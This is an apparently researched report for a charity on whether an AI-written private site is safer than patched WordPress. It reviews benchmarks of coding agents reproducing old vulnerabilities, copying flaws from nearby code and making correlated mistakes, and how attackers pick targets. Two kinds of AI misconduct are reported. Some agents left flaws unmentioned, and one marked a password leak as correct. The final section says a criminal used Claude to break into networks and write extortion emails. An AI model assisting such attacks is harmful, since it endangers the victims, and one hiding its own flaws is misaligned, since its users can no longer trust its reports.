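SusVibes allows an indirect comparison between agents and people, because every task comes from a place where human programmers introduced a vulnerability. Those programmers would score zero, so an agent that gets 11.8% right has avoided some mistakes that people made. This doesn't show that agents are safer than people, because the benchmark leaves out the features that people wrote safely the first time. But a low score isn't evidence that agents are worse either.

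A fair experiment would give people and agents the same tasks and instructions, then test their code with the same attacks. It would be expensive, since a person may need days to write a backend that an agent finishes in minutes. The result still wouldn't settle the charity's choice, because the charity would otherwise use WordPress, not a programmer's first attempt at a new site.

### Models that the tests haven't reached

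These tests don't cover the newest models. IOActive's *The Security Gap in AI Generated Code* (May 2026) compared 27 AI systems and still included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which date from 2024. Kabanov's July study predates Claude Opus 5.5, the GPT-6 models and Gemini 4. Veracode's October round included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, but Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, too late for any of these tests.

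Newer models may well write more secure code, since Anthropic's scores have been rising. But being better at programming doesn't guarantee better security. In one of Kabanov's tests, the model that produced the most working code came last for security.

The gap in the evidence is widest for the kind of work the charity has in mind. Veracode has tested newer models than the other researchers have, but only on single functions and without an agent's tools. The 41.8% figure for agents writing whole backends comes from a small OpenAI model several generations behind the company's current ones.

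## Whether models reproduce the flaws of existing software

Replacing a flawed program with AI-written code won't remove the flaws if the AI writes them into the replacement. This might happen because the AI learned insecure patterns from public code, because it memorized a particular program and reproduces it with the flaw, or because it copies a flaw from code it reads while working. There is evidence for all three, but much of the best evidence is for the last.

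### Insecure habits from training data

Language models learn to program from large collections of public code, which contain plenty of mistakes. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) examined The Stack v2, a public training collection of almost 600 million code samples. It used the version histories of open-source projects to check whether anyone had later changed each sample. Newer versions existed for 17% of the samples, and 17% of those newer versions were bug fixes. About 3% of the collection, or 17 million samples, is therefore code that somebody has since repaired. A cleaned version without duplicates still contained code affected by 6,947 known vulnerabilities (CVEs).

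A patch fixes the sites that install it but not the old code already copied into training data, so models could plausibly learn insecure patterns from that code. This doesn't prove that they do, and Jahanshahi and Mockus say only that such code "may contribute" to flaws in what models write. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with the vulnerable code and once without it, and compare the results.

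Later training can also change a model's habits, but Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) concluded in *From Model to Breach* that the security of open-weight models, which anyone can download, had "remained largely unchanged" in three years. They gave 15 of these models 17 of the risky situations from the 2021 Copilot study, and a scanner found flaws in 10% to 37% of the code that could run.

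Several of the models came in a basic version and an "instruct" version, which had extra training in following requests. From the basic to the instruct version, the vulnerable share fell from 28% to 12% for Qwen2.5-Coder, from 33% to 10% for CodeGemma, and from 32% to 12% for StarCoder-2. But it stayed the same for the smaller CodeLlama model and rose from 28% to 37% for the larger one. The extra training can apparently make a model's code less vulnerable, but not reliably.

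If the habits come from public code, models from different companies should make similar mistakes, because they learn from much of the same code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. People also often make those errors in C, so the cause could be the difficulty of the language as much as the training data.

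### LSCBench

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recreate flaws that existing software once had. Its benchmark, LSCBench, starts from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 came from public CVEs, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their companies' Java applications. For each one, the researchers had the vulnerable project and the fix. They removed part of the vulnerable project and asked an agent to write the missing part from a description.

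They did this at three sizes, which makes 450 tasks:

- In function tasks, the agent fills in the functions where the flaw was, about 155 lines on average.
- In file tasks, it writes whole files, about 1,800 lines on average.
- In repository tasks, it rebuilds a source tree, the folders that hold a project's code. These average about 4,100 lines.

The descriptions specify what the code must do but don't mention security. The agents could build and run the project, but they had no internet access and couldn't see the tests. Afterwards, one set of tests checked whether the code worked, and another attacked the running program to check for the old flaw.

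The researchers checked the tests by requiring the original vulnerable version to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version to pass both. They also made sure that the vulnerable version still failed after they pasted in the fix as comments, which have no effect when a program runs.

Six agents each tried every task once. One used a model from Anthropic, one used a model from OpenAI, and four used models from Chinese companies. The researchers later repeated the tasks with four of the six agents, adding one sentence that asked for secure code.

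| Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Vulnerabilities avoided at all three sizes | Works and is secure, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% | Not tested |

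Even Claude Fable 5 produced working, secure code for only a quarter of the tasks. About two-thirds of its answers worked but still had the flaw. It avoided just 12% of the vulnerabilities at all three sizes, so an agent that avoids a flaw once may well write it the next time.

Many of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and descriptions. This probably didn't give the model a large advantage, since it came third for security.

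### Which flaws the agents avoided

The results varied widely by type of weakness. These figures combine all six agents and all three sizes, without the added sentence.

| Type of weakness | Vulnerabilities | Attempts that worked and were secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Handling of files and paths | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection, including SQL injection | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialization (loading saved or uploaded data unsafely) | 7 | 19.0% |
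| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery (making a server fetch something it shouldn't) | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by whether a programmer can tell from the code itself which defence is needed. A careful programmer who writes a loop over a list checks whether the list is empty, and that check can prevent a memory error. But the code might not show which data a page is allowed to reveal, or which files a server is allowed to read for a visitor.

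In one task, the agents rebuilt part of the settings of syft, a tool that lists the components of a program. One setting was a password, but all six agents handled it like the other settings, so the tool included it in its reports. Claude Fable 5 confirmed that the new settings appeared in the reports and treated this as correct. Across all information-exposure tasks, only one of the 144 attempts passed both sets of tests.

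The charity's volunteer knows some of these unwritten rules, such as keeping donors' addresses out of error logs and letting only staff export the donor list. Putting such rules in the request would probably help, though Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

Agents wrote working, secure code in only 19% of attempts at LSCBench's eight SQL injection vulnerabilities, whereas models passed 84% of the SQL tasks in Veracode's single-function tests in October. The LSCBench vulnerabilities are probably harder to avoid because they come from real projects whose developers had already made the mistake. Models seem to have learned the standard defence but often fail to apply it in less obvious places.

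The agents' own tests didn't prevent them from reproducing old flaws. Kimi-K3 rebuilt a feature that imports settings from an uploaded file, then wrote 33 checks for it. It found and fixed a fault in how the feature handled damaged files, but never tested a malicious file, and the old flaw remained. Extra work didn't help much either. Three agents took about twice as many steps as Claude Fable 5 but secured fewer tasks.

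### Larger rewrites and a request for security

Wu and colleagues found that larger tasks reduced the share of code that worked, but not the share that was both working and secure. On average, the six agents wrote working code for 93% of function tasks and 80% of repository tasks. Their code was both working and secure for 22% of function tasks and 23% of repository tasks.

Wu and colleagues say that security held steady or improved for every agent, but their figures don't quite support this. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 20% on functions to 31% on repositories, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 23% to 16%, partly because more of its code didn't work. The fairest comparison uses the 52 vulnerabilities for which every agent's code worked at all three sizes. In that comparison, four agents wrote more secure code when they rebuilt a source tree, and two wrote less secure code.

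The researchers suggest that an agent filling a gap in old code tends to recreate the old design, while one building a whole module can choose a safer design. That would favour rewrites, but they didn't test this explanation. A large rewrite may also be less safe than a small one, because LSCBench checks for one old flaw however much code the agent writes, and a source tree of 4,000 lines has many more places for new flaws than a function of 155 lines.

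Asking for security made a much bigger difference than size did. Adding a sentence that asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities" raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of working, secure code by 21.5 points and barely changed how much of its code worked. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained 15.6 and 16.9 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1. These gains are mostly larger than those Kabanov found using a similar instruction with somewhat older models. The sentence is easy for the volunteer to add, but most tasks still failed with it, and it hardly helped with information exposure or server-side request forgery.

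### Comparing the rewrite with a patched original

The repaired version of each project would score 100% on LSCBench, because the benchmark includes only tasks whose tests that version passes. The unpatched version would score zero. A score of 25% therefore means that rewriting the code removed a known flaw much less reliably than installing the patch. Rewriting is still better than leaving the flaw in place, which matters to owners of software that will never get a patch.

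LSCBench can't show which version has fewer flaws overall, because it doesn't count new flaws in the rewrite or undiscovered flaws in the original. It also isn't a random sample of old vulnerabilities. When choosing CVEs, the researchers favoured large projects and fixes that changed many lines, so those cases are probably harder than average.

Most of the repository tasks also stop well short of a full rewrite. The researchers generally capped the code an agent had to replace at about 8,000 lines. The agent rebuilt the whole project for 68 of the 150 vulnerabilities, a larger part of it for 73, and only the files that the fix had changed for the other nine. In the partial rewrites, the new code had to fit the old code around it, a constraint the charity's new site wouldn't have.

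A smaller replacement can also avoid old flaws by leaving out features. Suppose, using invented numbers, that WordPress's developers have fixed 200 flaws, and only 20 of them were in features that the charity needs. In LSCBench, about 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working code still had the old flaw even with the added sentence. At that rate, the replacement would reproduce nine or ten of the 20 flaws. The charity would avoid 180 flaws by dropping features and only about ten because the agent wrote better code.

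Writing a test for each published flaw, as Nyffenegger recommends, might lower the 47%. The agents in LSCBench had no list of flaws to work from.

How closely the replacement imitates the original also matters. LSCBench's security tests attack each program from outside, so an agent fails when a known attack on the old code still works on the new code. Known attacks on the original could also work on a drop-in replacement such as vinext. But the charity's site would have its own forms and addresses, so a ready-made WordPress attack would probably fail there even if the site had the same type of flaw.

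### Flawed code recalled from memory

Security experts on Wu's team read 20 failed attempts by each of the six agents to see why they failed. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw, and occasionally loosened a strict check. Claude Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies.

One task came from libheif, a library for reading image files. The agents had to write a function that follows references from one image to another. Five agents safely handled images with no references. GPT-5.6 Sol did not check for such images, just as the original developers had not, and its program crashed on every malformed image in the tests.

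This shows that agents sometimes reproduce flaws from memory, but not how often. The experts read only failures, so they would have missed cases in which an agent remembered the repaired version and passed. Similar code also doesn't prove that an agent recalled the flaw, since two programmers can independently make the same simple mistake.

For *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich asked agents to write missing parts of well-known open-source projects and checked whether the agents said they remembered the original code. GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering it in its reasoning for 64% of its attempts, but never in its messages to the user. The other agents' reasoning wasn't readable, and they almost never mentioned remembering the code in their messages. The researchers couldn't tell whether the memories were accurate or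 which version of the code they came from.

GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source code in half of its attempts, but it had no network access. The latest source, like the copy of torchao that Karpathy's agent read, would have included fixes that a model may not have memorized.

### Flaws in the surrounding code

The ETH Zurich study was mainly meant to test whether agents copy flaws from code they can read. This is easier to test than whether they reproduce flaws from memory, because researchers can change the surrounding code while keeping the task the same.

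In one experiment, agents added a new web application to a folder of small, separate applications. The new application didn't depend on its neighbours in any of the 96 tasks. The researchers ran each task with an empty folder, with insecure neighbours and with secure ones. GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each made three attempts at each.

Compared with an empty folder, insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of working, secure applications by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbouring code raised it by 4.4 points. Both effects appeared in all three agents, although nobody had told them to look at the neighbouring code. Flaws that couldn't occur in the new application had little effect, so the agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than become generally careless.

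The other experiment used 20 known memory-safety flaws from five real projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed the code around each flaw and asked agents to write it again. They also edited similar code elsewhere in the project to create two versions, one with more secure examples and one with more insecure examples.

This time the surrounding code had a large effect. Across five agents, the share of secure answers was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%, and the least affected agent fell by 25 points.

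The 35.4 points can't be compared directly with the 3.4, because the first is the gap between secure and insecure examples and the second is the gap between insecure examples and none. For the web applications, the gap between secure and insecure examples is 7.8 points. The effect was probably larger in the real projects because agents had to read the existing code to do the task. The researchers also chose flaws for which similar code existed elsewhere, so the gap could well be smaller in ordinary work. They counted an answer as secure if the project built and a known attack failed, but didn't test whether the new code did everything it should.

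Developers can make the copying worse by asking an agent to follow a project's existing style. With that request, the gaps in the real projects grew to between 39 and 55 points. A warning about copying bugs, or a general request for security, reduced them to between 11 and 32 points. In the web applications, secure neighbouring code also helped less with the warning than with the request to follow its style. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, rather than copying only the good parts.

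The researchers then asked three agents about vulnerable code the agents had just written in the real projects. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. When asked why they had written it that way, they cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. The explanation a model gives after writing code may not be the real reason, but this one fits the experiment's results.

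The agents rarely mentioned the flaw before anyone asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its vulnerable answers and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did. The volunteer should therefore ask for a review after each piece of work, though the agent may report some bugs that aren't real. The researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so their figures don't show how often agents raise false alarms about safe code.

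### Starting in an empty repository

An agent that starts in an empty repository has neither insecure nor secure code to copy. In the web experiment, its results fell between those of agents working alongside insecure code and those of agents working alongside secure code. Starting afresh may therefore help an owner whose old code is full of unrepaired flaws. If the old code is well maintained, starting afresh loses an advantage, because an agent can copy good checks from existing code.

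As the agent adds code to an empty repository, its own work becomes the existing code. If it writes the login page first and gets a permission check wrong, that page becomes an example for the donor pages it writes next. Sun and colleagues warn that flaws could build up in this way, though they tested only one round of changes. They did find that when agents had instructions to follow the existing style, five neighbours had more effect than one, whether the effect was good or bad. The volunteer should therefore have the first few pages checked especially carefully.

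An agent that reads the old program while rewriting it isn't really starting from scratch. If the charity gives its agent a copy of WordPress to imitate, that copy should be patched.

### Whether one model's programs share flaws

Even if the charity's site avoids WordPress's old flaws, it may share flaws with other sites written by the same model. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models generate more than a thousand programs, most of them web applications such as shops and blogs. They scanned the programs for vulnerabilities and measured how often each one recurred.

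| Programs compared | Lowest rate of recurrence | Highest rate of recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| With the same feature | 31% (Grok) | 51% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| From reworded versions of the same request | 12% (Grok) | 36% (Composer) |
| In the same category, such as shops | 28% (Grok) | 46% (Composer) |
| In different categories | 42% (GPT-5.2) | 59% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

Kordonsky and colleagues conclude that many of the flaws reflect a model's general coding habits rather than the wording of a request or the kind of program. For every model, flaws recurred at a higher rate across categories than within one. Habits alone would make the two rates about equal, so some of the difference may come from how the researchers calculated them.

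Two scanners flagged the flaws, which are not proven vulnerabilities. In a manual check, 82% of one scanner's findings and 74% of the other's were real insecure patterns. The models are about a year old. The rates also have no human comparison, and programmers who learned from the same textbooks might repeat each other's mistakes too.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

People do repeat each other's mistakes, as a well-known experiment found. Engineers had proposed making critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions at once and using the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program.

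The programmers were students at two universities who worked without communicating. Each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some supporters of the method disputed the work, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

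*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs produced, 48 passed an entry test. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 of the million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

Changing the model or language didn't reliably prevent shared mistakes. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry error, using the wrong kind of circle around three points. Of the 158 pairs of programs by different agents whose failures the researchers could compare, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

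Programs can fail on the same tasks even when their writers haven't learned the same habits. Ghanem describes an older explanation by Eckhardt and Lee, that some tasks are hard for everyone. Suppose two programmers, working independently, each fail on 2% of easy tasks and 38% of hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Both fail on 0.04% of the easy tasks and 14.4% of the hard ones, an average of 7.2%. That is nearly double the 4% (20% × 20%) we would expect from their overall failure rates of 20% each.

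Comparing programs by the same model with programs by different models helps to separate a model's habits from the difficulty of the problems. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with twelve mostly small or older models and 224 programming problems. Programs by the same model failed on the same tests more often than programs by different models, so models do have habits of their own. But programs by different models also failed together much more often than chance would predict.

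The researchers then had groups of five programs vote on each answer. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so an owner who wants unusual code would do better to change the model than the prompt.

These three experiments tested whether programs gave correct answers, not whether they were secure. A failure that occurs on one in a million random inputs may never affect an ordinary user, but an attacker can search for an input that triggers it.

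LSCBench provides similar evidence about security. At least one of its six agents wrote working, secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for Claude Fable 5 alone. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that a second model could catch some of the first one's mistakes. But nobody would know in advance which agent to trust on which task, and all six failed on the other 252.

Of 450 tasks, Claude Fable 5 secured 113 and GPT-5.6 Sol secured 111. If their successes were independent, they would have about 28 in common (113 × 111 ÷ 450). They had 62 in common, so the two agents differ, but much less than two unrelated programmers would.

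This weakens the argument that AI could end software monocultures by giving every owner a different program. Suppose 1,000 charities have the same model write their sites, and 40% of the sites get the same type of flaw in the login page. (The numbers are invented, but Kordonsky and colleagues measured similar rates.) An attacker might not be able to use one attack on all 400, because the sites would have different code and addresses. That is still much better than 1,000 copies of one vulnerable product.

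However, an attacker who had broken into one of those sites would probably find it easier to break into the next. If this raised the chance of finding each flaw in the charity's site from 1% to 2%, the site's expected loss would rise from £10,000 to £20,000.

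## Whether attackers leave uncommon software alone

The estimates for the charity's private site assume that an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each of its flaws in a year. Supporters of from-scratch code would put the chance much lower, because they expect few attackers to look. How many look depends on the kind of attack. Some attackers search the internet for one product with a published flaw. Others try common mistakes on every site they can reach, or choose a victim first and then look for a way in.

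### Scanning for one product

Leonid Bugaev, an engineer at the software company Tyk, once wrote a scanner to find organisations that used Tyk's open-source product. He recalls in *Death of Security by Obscurity* (2026) that it could scan the whole public internet, or at least every address in the older IPv4 system, within hours. Attackers with an exploit for a WordPress flaw can find WordPress sites just as quickly.

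A WordPress exploit, even one that used a flaw nobody had published yet, would do nothing to the charity's private site. Bugaev cites the security company VulnCheck, which found that 32.1% of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2025 showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE numbers were published. Even an owner who installs every patch immediately may be too late for those.

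Attackers can keep scanning for a flaw for years. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, examined how often attackers used the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Nearly half of the flaws with any detectable activity were under attack on an average of 96% of days. Four-fifths of that group had received their CVE numbers before 2024.

A patched WordPress site is as safe from attacks on old flaws as a private site is. The private site therefore has an advantage mainly before the WordPress site's owner installs a patch. Many organisations patch slowly. Verizon found that they took a median of 43 days to completely fix a flaw on CISA's list, and that 60% to 70% of cases were still open after a week. The charity would probably patch much faster, since WordPress can update itself.

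Scans for flaws in shared software such as nginx or PHP would still find the private site.

### Probing for common mistakes

Bugaev suggests putting a simple web application on a new internet address and watching its log. Within minutes, he says, requests arrive for WordPress pages, old plugins and administration pages, including attempts to exploit software the server doesn't run. He calls most of it "dumb traffic".

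Much of that traffic would fail against a private site because it targets particular products. But a probe for an unprotected administration page can succeed on any site that has one, whoever wrote the code. Bugaev gives no counts, and a log of requests doesn't show how often they work. His experience is good evidence that strangers' software will contact the charity's site almost immediately, but much weaker evidence that it will break in.

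Uncommon code gives little protection when it contains a common mistake. AI-written code may be especially exposed, since models tend to repeat their mistakes. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at Georgia Tech, warns in the university's *Bad Vibes* that an attacker who finds a pattern in one AI-written project could scan thousands of others for it. He was describing code repositories, which outsiders can often read. On the charity's site, an attacker would instead have to recognise the mistake from the site's replies.

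Automated probes are also likely to miss flaws that depend on what the program is for. Suppose one donor can open another donor's receipt. A simple probe would miss this, because finding it requires an account and an understanding that the receipt belongs to somebody else.

It is therefore too simple to give every flaw a 1% chance of discovery. Suppose two of the private site's 20 flaws are of the common kind, each with a 5% chance of discovery, and the other 18 each have a 0.1% chance. (These numbers are invented, like those in the original table.) With the same 50% chance of use and £100,000 of damage, the two common flaws add £5,000 to the expected loss and the other 18 add £900. The total of £5,900 is nearly three times the £2,000 for patched WordPress. If the volunteer found and fixed the two common flaws, the private site would be the safer choice.

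### Attacks on a chosen victim

Someone who wants this charity's donor list will attack whatever software it uses. If the charity runs patched WordPress, the attacker needs a zero-day, a badly written plugin or a way in that bypasses the software. Few people have a WordPress zero-day, and those who do can use it on much richer victims.

The attacker also has to find a new flaw in the private site. But its code may have had only one tester, and its flaws may be easier to find than any left in WordPress. The private site is probably less safe against this kind of attack unless someone has tested it well.

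An attacker may not need a software flaw. In Verizon's data, 16% of breaches began with phishing and 6% with pretexting, in which an attacker invents a situation to win someone's trust, often by phone. Another 13% began with misused passwords or other credentials, and attackers used credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches.

Motives matter too, because the argument from popularity applies mostly to attackers who want money. Verizon found a financial motive in 98% of breaches at financial and insurance organisations, but in only 78% at educational ones, where 21% involved espionage. A charity that shelters political dissidents can't assume, as a food bank probably can, that most attackers want money.

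| Kind of attack | Effect of uncommon code | Private site compared with patched WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for one product's flaw | Blocks the attack, unless the flaw is in shared software underneath | Safer before a patch is installed, about equal afterwards |
| Probing for common mistakes | Little | Probably less safe, unless someone has checked for those mistakes |
| Attack on a chosen victim | Forces the attacker to find a new flaw | Probably less safe, unless the code is well tested |

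### Which flaws attackers use

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is the best-known public record of flaws that attackers have used. It grew by 245 entries in 2025 to 1,484, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries*. Ransomware groups, which lock or steal data and demand payment, had used 24 of the flaws added that year.

The figure of 245 is much lower than the roughly 400 in the NCSC comparison near the start of this reference. The lower figure is probably right, because the security company Cyble gives KEV totals of 1,239 at the end of 2024 and 1,484 a year later, which also differ by 245. With more than 40,000 new CVE numbers in the year, there was about one new KEV entry for every 160 new CVEs, rather than one for every hundred. This ratio is rough because some of the new entries were for older flaws.

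By 10 May 2026, the catalogue had 1,590 entries, according to the unofficial dashboard *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Microsoft had 370 of them (23%), and the 15 vendors with the most entries together had about 61%. This fits the idea that attackers concentrate on software with many users.

Attackers also exploit less widely used software. Ivanti, which sells software for managing and connecting to company networks, had 34 entries, while Linux had 25, even though far more computers run Linux. A flaw in a product that controls access to a company's network can be valuable to attackers even if the product has few customers. One of the newest entries in May was for LiteLLM, the AI library that attackers had compromised in March. It is popular among AI developers but has far fewer users than Windows.

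### Why private programs are missing

The charity's private site could never realistically appear in the KEV catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry:

- The flaw has a CVE number.
- There is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it or tried to.
- Owners have a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor.

A break-in at the private site would satisfy only the second condition. The site would normally fail the first, because the CVE Program advises against numbering flaws in products that were never public, and probably the third, because it has no vendor to issue an update.

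For well-known products, the second condition is fairly easy to meet. CISA counts a failed attack on a honeypot, a decoy computer that researchers set up to attract attackers, though it doesn't count scanning. It could add an entry after one criminal tried a new WordPress exploit on a decoy and failed, but the catalogue could stay the same even if criminals broke into 1,000 private sites through 1,000 different flaws. The absence of private programs from the catalogue is therefore not evidence that attackers leave them alone.

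Verizon's data should be less biased, because the company starts with breaches and asks how each one began. Its latest report covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, drawn from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate break-ins. The incidents occurred between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

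Attackers began 31% of these breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that exploitation had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in. Verizon widened the gap slightly by starting to count pretexting separately. Credential abuse accounted for 13% of breaches, and Verizon says it would have been 16% under the old method.

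A break-in through a private program can count towards the 31% only if someone notices it, works out how it happened and reports it to one of Verizon's contributors. A small charity might never notice the break-in. Verizon also says it collected more data in bulk this year from major extortion and espionage campaigns. Campaigns of that size often use one flaw in one product against many organisations, so this change probably increased the share of popular software in the data.

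Verizon's detailed figures on patching have the same bias as CISA's KEV catalogue, because they cover only flaws in the catalogue. Verizon acknowledges that attackers also exploit flaws with no CVE number. A better test would take similar organisations, some using popular products and others private ones, and compare how many in each group had break-ins. Neither the catalogue nor Verizon's report makes that comparison.

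The 31% gives a rough limit on what better software could achieve. If the charity faced the same mix of attacks as the organisations in Verizon's data, a site with no flaws would have blocked the first step in fewer than a third of those attacks. The charity's mix could easily be different.

### Flaws traced to AI coding tools

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab has tried to count published vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced. Its *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them high or critical in severity.

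The project starts with public security advisories and looks for the change that fixed each flaw. It then traces the faulty lines back through the program's history to the change that introduced them, and checks whether that change names an AI tool, for example as a co-author. Finally, it uses a language model to assess whether the change caused the flaw, which removes cases in which an AI tool merely edited the same file.

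Vibe Security Radar misses many flaws in AI-written code. It can't detect AI-written code if the AI tool left no mark or someone removed it. It also needs a public fix, which only about 11,000 of the 46,831 advisories (24%) had. It doesn't cover closed-source programs, so it would never count flaws in the charity's private site. The language model can also misclassify a case, and tracing a flaw sometimes leads to the wrong code change.

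Zhao, who works on the project, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the project's count, then 74, was a lower bound and not a ratio. He estimated the true number was five to ten times higher, which would be roughly 400 to 800 based on the later count of 78.

His estimate is based on projects such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. OpenClaw appears to be largely vibe-coded, but most signs of AI use have disappeared, and Zhao's team could link only about 20 of the advisories to AI tools. If AI tools caused all 300, the true number would be 15 times the confirmed one. Other projects may keep much better records, so that multiple isn't a reliable estimate for all software.

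Georgia Tech's count of vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The project had found about 18 in all of 2025. The rise may have happened because developers used AI for more of their code, or used tools that leave clearer signs of AI use, and doesn't show that AI-written code got worse. Georgia Tech says that Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most cases partly because they leave the clearest signs.

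### Flaws in particular AI-built programs

The flaws on Georgia Tech's list include three in published programs that the project attributes to code Claude Code helped to write. In MyTube, a flaw in how the program registered passkeys let a stranger become an administrator without logging in. Anchorr, which connects to the chat service Discord, had a cross-site scripting flaw that let ordinary Discord users take all of the program's secrets. The program qui trusted requests from any website. The project rates the Anchorr and qui flaws as critical.

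The first and third are failures to restrict access, the sort of mistake that LSCBench's agents also made often.

The project doesn't record who found each flaw or whether criminals used it. Zhao says the vulnerabilities his team found "lead to breaches", but the university's article doesn't name any breaches. A competitor and security companies reported the flaws in vinext.

CyberScoop's *Vibe coding is here to stay. Can it ever be secure?* mentions stories of attackers quickly using basic flaws to break into sites and apps built almost entirely by AI. If the stories are accurate, they count against the idea that attackers ignore new and obscure software. But CyberScoop names no victims, and such stories leave out the sites that attackers ignored.

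Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, also told CyberScoop that AI-built programs tend to contain leftover material that can help an attacker understand the code. The charity's volunteer could ask the agent to remove test pages and unused files before the site goes online.

### When understanding a program becomes cheap

Bugaev agrees that attackers used to prefer popular products, where they could reuse an exploit. They might scan a niche system, but they "rarely understood" it, because that took too much skilled work. Scanning already took little work, and AI has now made understanding a system easy too.

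Bugaev's main evidence is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners used the model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for vulnerabilities. They found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity in the first month. In May 2026, Bugaev expected open models to catch up in around six months. If he is right, anyone could have a similarly capable model by about the end of the year.

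He also tells owners to assume that their source code has already leaked. GitHub has a large security team, unlike the charity with its one volunteer, but in May attackers copied around 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories after compromising one employee's device through a malicious code editor extension. The malicious version had been in Microsoft's marketplace for about 18 minutes.

Before AI, a criminal who collected the charity's code along with thousands of other files would probably have ignored it. Now the criminal could use a model to search all the files for programs with serious flaws. Being uncommon therefore gives code less protection, even if nobody sets out to steal the charity's code in particular.

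Bugaev sells a tool called Proof that checks software for missing safeguards, so he benefits if readers are worried. His argument also applies less well to one-off programs. In his most alarming example, a "kid in a basement" builds an exploit for one codebase, scans the internet for every copy and attacks them all. There is only one copy of the charity's site. AI makes it easier to attack, but doesn't increase the number of victims the same exploit can reach.

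The searches he describes also had advantages that an outsider's wouldn't. Cloudflare tried Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own repositories, so it had the source code. It found that the model needed narrow tasks, a way to check the results and information about how each system fitted together. Someone attacking the charity's site wouldn't normally have the code. Bugaev puts attacks with the source code in "a different category" from attacks without it.

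Attackers' lack of access to the code may not protect the site for long, though. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Schneier, Schneier on Security, October 2025) reports that XBOW, an AI company, submitted more than 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months through HackerOne, a service through which companies invite outsiders to test their systems. Many of those systems are live websites with private code. XBOW's results are therefore better evidence about the charity's situation than a search of open-source projects, although XBOW had permission to test and could take its time.

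### How criminals have used AI

Reports of real attacks suggest that AI also reduces the work attackers have to do after a break-in. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a criminal who used Claude to automate a series of thefts. According to Schneier, Adkins and Evron, the criminal used Claude to break into networks, collect credentials, choose which data to steal, set the amount to demand from each victim and word the extortion emails.

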